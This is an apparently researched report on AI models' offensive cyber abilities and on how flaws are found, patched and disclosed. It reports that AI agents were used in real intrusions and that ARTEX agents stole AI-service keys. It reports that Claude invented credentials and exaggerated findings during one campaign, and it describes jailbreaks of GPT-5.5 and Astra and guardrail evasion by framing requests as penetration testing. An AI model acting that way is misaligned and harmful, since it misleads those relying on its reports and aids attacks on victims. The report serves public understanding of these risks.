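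A long chain of steps makes such scores sensitive to small improvements. If each step succeeded independently with probability p, a model would finish the whole attack with probability

p^32.

If the chance of success at each step is 0.963, the model would finish 30 percent of the time. At 0.984, it would finish 60 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, because real agents can go back and retry a step, but it shows how a model that is slightly more reliable at each step can finish twice as often. Luck could also explain some of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If they were equally good and finished 9 of their 20 attempts between them, the later one would still get six or more of those nine about 18 percent of the time.

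As of 26 October 2026, AISI had not announced a newer result for either network in the title of any post on its blog. The figures do not cover later models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. AISI uses a set of self-contained tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a web application. It timed human experts on over a third of them and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then uses a model's success rates across all the tasks to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

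AISI then fits a curve to the results of the best models over time:

horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t/d),

where d is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated d at 8 months, which means the horizon grows 2.8 times in a year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9 times in a year. Leaving out any single model moved this estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals, found a similar pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) gives its estimate as 5.7 months since 2024.

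Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the curve predicted. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed every task that AISI rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI does not know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

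Its test set may be too small to tell, since only six tasks are that long and AISI has few human timings for them. A model that could do only 80 percent of such tasks would still have about a one in four chance of being able to do all six if they were picked at random (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. Attempts on the simulated networks could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that more tokens would improve the results further. An attacker who can afford more tokens could therefore get more from a model than its horizon suggests.

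Other features of the tests make attacks look easier than they are. The simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alert. In a real firm, an alert at step 9 might lead someone to disconnect the machine. AISI cautions that its results do not show how these abilities carry over to defended systems, and it is building networks with active defences.

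### From publication to exploitation

If attackers were already using this ability widely, they might be exploiting newly published flaws sooner. Garrity (2026) examined this in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. He counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026, and measured the time from each flaw's publication in the public catalogue to that evidence. The table groups his counts.

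| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |

The median fell from 120 days to 80 because fewer of the flaws had been public for over a year. The drop is weak evidence that attackers sped up, since the share exploited within a month barely changed, from 38.0 to 38.6 percent. The share exploited by the day of publication also fell, to 23.4 percent, close to the 23.6 percent that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives for 2024.

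These are shares of exploited flaws, not of all published ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly published flaws rose 45 percent from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones rose 10 percent. One flaw was newly exploited for about every 70 published. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports a similar pattern for the second quarter, although it describes the window between disclosure and attack as "collapsing". Disclosures of serious flaws doubled in a year, while newly exploited flaws rose by at most 40 percent.

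The counts also depend on who compiles them. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 exploited flaws, and the US government's catalogue lists 82. Flashpoint, like VulnCheck, sells threat intelligence.

Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for paying clients, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that the mean time to exploit a flaw was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers struck on average a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports means of 63 days for 2018 and minus one day for 2024. Nearly all of the fall had therefore happened by 2024, when, according to AISI, no model could yet complete an expert-level hacking task.

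A mean can also mislead here. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though they waited for the patch in nine cases out of ten. The cases are also not typical, because Mandiant (2026) bases its metrics on its own investigations of targeted attacks, which mostly reach it because a victim needed specialist help.

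Garrity traced 1,061 flaws that people discovered with AI and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same as the rate for all flaws. He concludes that the evidence available does not justify the alarm about AI-assisted discovery. That holds for the flaws in his data up to June, but he notes that exploitation often comes to light months or years later. His data also covers only catalogued flaws in software products. It leaves out attacks in which an agent guesses a firm's password, and by autumn agents were making many attacks of that sort.

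### Attacks that used AI agents

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It reported that the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of decisions.

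Some security researchers doubted that the agent had acted so independently. They also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let others check its account. Anthropic conceded that Claude had sometimes invented credentials or exaggerated what it had found, so the attackers had to check its results.

The evidence from 2026 is better because it comes from several governments and companies. Much of it concerns ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a firm's systems at its request to find weaknesses. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), an operator types in a target and an aim, and ARTEX divides the job into smaller tasks. AI agents then carry out the tasks with existing hacking tools, choosing each step based on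 what the last one found. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one from an outside supplier.

The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX around the world since at least August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), some of them went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, but other people's copies remain available. The following cases come from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

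| Attackers | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with China | Over 2,250 Microsoft 365 customer environments, reached through the supplier ConnectWise | At least 162 compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| A South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, seven suspects arrested |
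| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |

Accounts differ on two of these cases. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the ConnectWise attack gave access to all 2,250 environments, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress counted 162 compromised environments, which fits NDTV Profit's account better. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. Both numbers for that group are credited to the security company CrowdStrike, and the difference is unexplained.

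If the lower figures are right, about 7 percent of the attempts through ConnectWise and about 4 percent of Vapor Panda's attempts succeeded. An attacker can accept low success rates when an agent does the work. In earlier years, a small group would have had to choose a few of those 200 organisations to spend its time on.

The NCSC, the British agency where David C works, reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen significantly since September. Some led to break-ins and others put services out of action. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* relays the agency's finding that the attackers used default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems, and weaknesses in the interfaces programs use to exchange data, rather than new or known vulnerabilities. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds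 the agency's warning that an attacker can now find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

An earlier NCSC assessment had forecast that AI tools would make this kind of intrusion available to more states and criminals in the period to 2027. The agency's yearly totals are harder to interpret. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* (2025). But in The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), the agency's head still speaks of four a week, or about 208 a year. The agency may have changed how it classifies attacks. The latest total also stops just before the rise that the agency described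 in November.

### Why real attacks look simpler than the tests

None of these reports describes an agent doing to a well-defended company what Mythos Preview did to AISI's simulated one. The tests may overstate what models can do in practice. The FBI finds that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that can set off alerts, but models aren't penalized for this in AISI's networks. Cheating that the scoring misses may also inflate AISI's results. Still, noisy traffic protects a company only if somebody reacts in time, which is hard to do within three hours in the middle of the night.

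Attackers also seem to use weaker models than the ones that set records. On the ARTEX installations that the FBI analysed, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI says this is because these models are capable enough, are cheap, and show no visible guardrails when a request is presented as penetration testing. Safeguards on American models may therefore explain part of the gap, and so may Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public.

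It is hard to say how much they account for, because determined attackers can get around safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The attacker in the South Korean bank case used Claude despite its safeguards, and the NCSC reports that some attackers buy access from illegal resellers.

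A simpler explanation is that attackers rarely need a better model. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* summarises the agency's finding that most successful attacks still rely on known flaws, weak passwords and deceiving people. A gang that can get into a supplier's portal with a default password gains little from a model that can complete 32 difficult steps, but it may gain more from cheaper computing. Amazon's security researchers found ARTEX agents that stole keys to paid AI services and used them to pay for the search for more.

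This explanation fits the autumn attacks best, but it is only partly reassuring. Once attackers run out of firms with default passwords, they will have a reason to try harder targets, and by then they will have access to better models.

Some advanced attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days, and SecurityWeek reports that 34 percent of victims learned of the break-in from an outsider. HaystackID's *Twenty-Two Seconds to Hand Off* (2026) gives a median of 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got jobs under false identities. Late discovery is a weaker explanation for the absence of extortion attacks, since a gang that wants a ransom has to tell its victim.

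## How fast flaws are found, checked and fixed

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose a model scans the office agent's PDF library and reports that a certain file crashes it. Someone still has to triage this candidate flaw, and the library's maintainers, who may be volunteers, have to patch it. The flaw can wait in a queue at each step.

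The best public record of these queues comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview. Selected partners scan their own code, and Anthropic scans open-source projects.

### From 6,202 findings to 75 patches

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity ("serious" in the table).

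| Step | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw serious | 6,202 | |
| People checked it | 1,752 | 28.2% of 6,202 |
| They found it was real | 1,587 | 90.6% of 1,752 |
| They found it was real and serious | 1,094 | 62.4% of 1,752 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 | |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 | 14.2% of 530 |

Anthropic used the 62.4 percent to project how many serious flaws the scan would turn out to contain:

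6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870,

or "nearly 3,900". The projection assumes that the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones. If the checkers began with the most convincing candidates, fewer of the rest will hold up.

In May most of these flaws, 4,450 candidates, were waiting for someone to check them. Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws, and 455 reported ones were waiting for a patch. The numbers don't subtract exactly from one row to the next, because Anthropic sends maintainers some findings unchecked when they ask for them. It had sent 1,129 that way, including 175 that the model rated serious.

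Checking a flaw is slow because people do it. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report.

Anthropic said the patch count was low because most reports were only a few weeks old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. It also reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only finished patches, so it leaves out the flaws that were taking longest.

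### What the November numbers count

Anthropic's public dashboard of 2 November covers flaws of every severity. The definitions below come partly from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Count | Number | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix |
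| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after review and 3,225 without it |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied (71.5% of those reported) |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer released a fix after the report (12.4% of those reported) |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts far fewer fixes, 217, and calls the result a "staggering failure". His number comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two numbers and explains that the 217 are the part of the 629 that the ledger marks as "fixed". The ledger may lag behind the dashboard because Anthropic reveals a finding's details there only when the disclosure period ends.

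The choice of source affects the trend even more than the total. VulnCheck reports that the ledger's count of fixes rose by only 15 between early September and November, from 202 to 217. But Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September. By the dashboard's count, maintainers released 208 more patches in about two months, so fixing was slow but had not stalled.

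The percentages are also easy to misread. The 217 fixes are 0.57 percent of all candidates, and the 629 patches are 1.7 percent. Neither percentage is a good measure of maintainers' work, because maintainers have never seen most of the candidates. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5 percent. He also describes the 4,866 reported findings as almost 13 percent of 5,276, but they are 92 percent of that number and almost 13 percent of all candidates.

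Anthropic's ledger marks a finding as a "duplicate" when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also cites the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them, which misreads the term. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for VulnCheck's worry. That is a small number compared with the 2,736 findings then in the ledger, but it counts only rediscoveries that led to a patch.

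VulnCheck's argument about the 94.2 percent rate is stronger, because the rate covers only the sixth of the candidates that the firms have reviewed, and some of the flaws counted as valid are ones that maintainers see no reason to fix. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the argument, as Cornelißen points out, but Anthropic has one too.

### The queue for checking

VulnCheck recorded 26,153 candidates in early September and 37,966 on 2 November, an increase of about 11,800 in two months. In Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company wrote that people had reviewed about 6,000 in six months, or roughly 2,000 every two months. The queue therefore grew by

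11,800 − 2,000 = 9,800

in two months. If Anthropic stopped scanning and the firms continued at 1,000 a month, they would need more than two and a half years to review the remaining 31,590 candidates. In practice the work is smaller than that, because some candidates are duplicates and others go to maintainers unreviewed.

There are also delays between confirming flaws and reporting them. Of the 6,009 flaws that the firms confirmed, Anthropic had sent out 1,862 as reviewed reports. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or already known, but Anthropic concedes that many real flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity.

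Developers can't easily speed up checking by trusting the model's findings. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview, and its team considers the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Yet Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports Cloudflare's warning that many findings were still false and needed human review. The problem was worst in programs written in C and C++, the languages used for much of the internet's basic software.

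Since 8 October, Anthropic has offered OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings straight to projects that sign up. This removes the wait for a reviewer by leaving the review to the maintainers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that outside testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but duplicates of known issues or other findings, and one invalid.

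### What maintainers receive

Maintainers disagree about how good these reports are. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the web, told Help Net Security that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's are now as good as human-written ones and sometimes better. He especially values reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them at once.

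The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have had a worse experience. In May, Mythos Preview produced five "confirmed" findings in curl. After hours of checking, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck, citing a LinkedIn post by Stenberg, says that of 34 published reports, the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. The 19 rejected reports were 76 percent of the 25 they had decided on.

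Testers accepted 85 of 97 findings while curl's maintainers accepted 6 of 25, partly because the code differs. The 97 findings came from 48 projects, whereas curl is a single project whose code people have searched for flaws for many years. Testers and maintainers also apply different standards. An outside firm may confirm that a function crashes when it receives a malformed value, while the maintainer knows that no attacker can supply that value.

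The same knowledge affects severity ratings. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. A maintainer who prioritized reports by Claude's ratings would therefore spend much of their time on flaws that could have waited.

Some of the reports were also duplicates. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The November dashboard lists 3,225, because Anthropic stopped counting the many reports that described the same bug as another, along with some it had withdrawn. Maintainers had already received the reports that were removed from the count.

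Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. Its maintainers no longer have to handle each of these reports in secret, but attackers can read them too. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and Anthropic offers the service to projects that keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects that can't keep up may have the most unfixed flaws, but they get little from the service.

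### Companies that fix their own code

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a weaker model, Opus 4.7. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had found. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to businesses fixing their own code. A company doing this needs no outside report or disclosure deadline and can tell its programmers to put other work aside.

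In *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI did not count patches, but many of these flaws were probably fixed, because software companies usually publish a flaw together with its patch.

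A survey of Glasswing partners is less encouraging. The broadcaster CNA reported on 6 October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's scanning added 5,500 up to October, and more than 33,000 of the total were serious. The Italian site Punto Informatico adds that only 33 organisations supplied the data and that over 9,300 patches had come out so far. That is about 7 percent of roughly 135,000 flaws, compared with 12.4 percent for open-source reports. The two shares are not quite comparable, since one patch can fix several flaws and the partners chose what to include. Still, the survey suggests that companies also find flaws much faster than they fix them, even in code they own.

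Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because most partners did not take part in the survey. If so, the number of unfixed flaws may also be several times higher.

Checking flaws carefully before reporting them may help get them fixed. Cornelißen's small scanning project has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, each with proof that a maintainer can reproduce, and he says 80 percent now have a fix. He averages eight reports per project and Anthropic averages about 7.5, so the number of reports per project does not explain why a much larger share of his led to fixes. His figures cover few projects, and nobody else has checked them.

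### Thirty days instead of ninety

For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish details after 30 days (down from 90) if the flaw is serious and after 45 days if it is not. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If the maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, down from 30, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, as its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out. The seven-day deadline for flaws already under attack stays the same.

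Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* quotes Anthropic's reasons for the change. The old deadlines assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, and Anthropic thinks both assumptions are now false. It reports that others find the same flaws more often as models improve, but it has published little data on how often this happens. The claim about fixing is weaker, because most of the flaws Anthropic has reported remain unpatched, even though models help to write patches. Anthropic still has unpublished reports of serious flaws that are more than 90 days old, and it is giving those maintainers a final 30 days before it publishes.

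The harm from the shorter deadline depends on how many reports arrive together. Suppose the PDF library's makers receive eight serious flaws on the same day, and each takes the average two weeks to patch. If they work on one at a time, they finish the sixth patch on day 84, within the old deadline. Under the new deadline, they would finish only two patches, or three with the extension. Anthropic would then publish five or six unpatched flaws in a library that the office agent uses every day.

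Anthropic plans to avoid this by agreeing on a workable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. Each flaw's deadline starts when it is reported, so slower reporting gives maintainers more time per flaw. But maintainers can't start work on flaws Anthropic hasn't reported yet, and other people may find those flaws first.

The shorter deadlines also do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. A project that asks for unreviewed reports therefore has more checking to do but no fixed deadline.

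### Patches written by models

A model that has found a flaw can often propose a fix, and Anthropic includes the fix with its report when its tools produce one. In the race Landolt and colleagues describe, a proposed fix mostly shortens the step in which the defender creates the patch.

An exploit helps test a patch. The library's makers can run the malicious PDF before and after applying the patch to see whether the exploit still works. But a patch that rejects only that file would pass this test and leave the library open to attack. The makers also need to check whether a slightly different file can reach the same flaw by another route, and whether ordinary invoices still open correctly.

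People therefore still approve the patches. TNW (2026) reports that a scanning service Anthropic announced in August requires a person to review every patch before anyone applies it. Anthropic is also giving $35 million in credits for open-source security. Some of the grants will pay for patching widely used projects and automating the work so that other projects can copy it. Others will support designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Credits for AI models make it cheaper to produce candidate patches, but don't by themselves give maintainers more hours to review those patches.

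### The American clearinghouse

If several organisations scan the same library, its makers can receive a report of the same flaw from each of them. On 14 July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to reduce this duplication. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly. An official said that the clearinghouse would stop participants from scanning for the same flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and have engineers from government and industry decide which to fix first and help fix them. Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a web platform operated by Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.

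This could help with checking, which has the longest queue, because once one team has confirmed a flaw, nobody else needs to repeat the work. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. Companies take part voluntarily. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned in July that the main legal protections for companies sharing such information ran only to 30 September 2026.

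The government left other questions open at the launch, including how the programme chooses which software to test and how long it keeps findings among its participants, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be an attractive target for attackers, and the administration had not explained how it would protect the data. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

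### Systems that cannot be patched quickly

A desktop program that uses a PDF library can update itself overnight, but a machine that controls a factory line may use the same library. The machine's owner has to wait for the manufacturer to approve the new version and then for a day when the line can stop. Anthropic expects 30 days to be too short for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to deploy, and will agree on a timetable with the vendor. It makes the same exception for flaws in an internet protocol, where someone has to change the specification before anyone can fix the programs that follow it.

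Owners of such systems need protection that works while the flaw remains. Computing reports that Cloudflare advises layered defences, such as network controls that stop an intruder on one machine from reaching the others. For instance, the factory could keep the controller off the network that receives e-mail.

Developers can also remove code from an attacker's reach without knowing whether it contains a flaw. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for needlessly exposed code in 25 large projects. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, anyone on the internet could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code without logging in, because the program could run them before checking whether the owner had enabled that feature. The developers changed this in version 10.6, which puts about 20 percent of the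 code out of reach of users who haven't logged in. Such a change protects against every undiscovered flaw in the closed-off code, so nobody has to find, check and report them one by one. It doesn't protect code that must stay exposed, such as the part of a PDF library that reads the file.

### Which steps keep pace

Comparing the dashboard's figures for May and November gives an average speed for each step of the open-source work. The May figures come from Anthropic and from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The number reviewed by May is the 1,726 flaws confirmed by then divided by the confirmation rate of 90.8 percent.

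| Step | By 22 May | By 2 November | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models found a candidate | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| A firm reviewed it | about 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Anthropic reported it | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Maintainers patched it | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Flaws are found more than three times as fast as they are reviewed. They are reported nearly as fast as they are reviewed, but only because Anthropic sends most reports without a review. Maintainers receive reports about seven times as fast as they release patches. Many reports need no patch, as curl's experience shows, but even if two-thirds of them described no real flaw, maintainers would still receive seven real flaws a day and patch three.

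The maintainers have sped up, having patched 6 percent of reported flaws by May and 12 percent by November, though in May most reports were still new. But the number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled over the same period, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Only some companies working on their own code, such as Mozilla, appear to fix serious flaws about as fast as models find them.

These figures don't cover installation, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to an October 2026 headline in Infosecurity Magazine. At that pace, if a software library is patched within two weeks, a firm using it could still be running the flawed version more than two months later.

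## How a developer decides to hold a system back

Maintainers patch flaws more slowly than models find them, so releasing a stronger model can give attackers more unpatched flaws to exploit. A developer that expects this can hold the model back. The largest developers have written rules for that decision, but the rules leave much to judgement. In 2026, developers also held models back for faults that had little to do with hacking ability.

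### From threshold to release

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Defining it early helps because a company with a finished model to sell has a reason to set the threshold just above that model's abilities.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In OpenAI's August 2026 wording, a model is "Critical" if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets "given only a high level desired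 goal". OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because it could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits but could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself.

Once a developer has set a threshold, it tests the model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies share an intention to draw out a model's full abilities. A model that gets poor tools or too few attempts looks safer than it is. The policies also specify when to test, which can be during training, before release and after release.

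The developer then judges its safeguards. OpenAI, for example, estimates how likely severe harm is when people use the model with its safeguards in place. A model that can write dangerous exploits may therefore be fit for release if outside users can almost never get it to write one. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

The model's level determines what has to wait for those safeguards. OpenAI does not release a High model until it considers the risks "sufficiently minimized". For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The company therefore has to decide whether its own staff and systems can use a model, known as internal deployment, before it decides whether customers can. Employees of OpenAI, which wants to sell the model, judge what counts as sufficient.

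### Promises that depend on competitors

METR's list of common elements includes conditions for halting deployment and for halting development. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on plans for future safety work and on reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

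The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. An objection is that the promise now lapses when competition is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have a lead that would oblige it to pause.

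Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say publicly that it has done so.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low. The review also covers large-scale internal use if the model could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's rule for internal work covers more subjects, including hacking, but applies only at the highest level.

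### GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal tests had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra until stronger safeguards were in place, according to SecurityBuzz's *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability*.

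OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after more tests in which Astra discovered two zero-days and combined them into one attack. It was the first Critical rating the company had given any model. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning.

The version of Astra that customers received refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report. OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists a less restricted version. OpenAI could sell Astra for office work and programming because it could withhold the most dangerous ability separately.

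How well this works depends on the refusals. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5 percent of the requests still got past the refusals. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight versions of a request would succeed at least once with a probability of

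1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51.

OpenAI also monitors use and can close accounts, so a real attacker may not get eight attempts.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with security. A customer using ChatGPT may get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI also admits that the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from finding flaws in their own systems.

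### GPT-6.1 Astra

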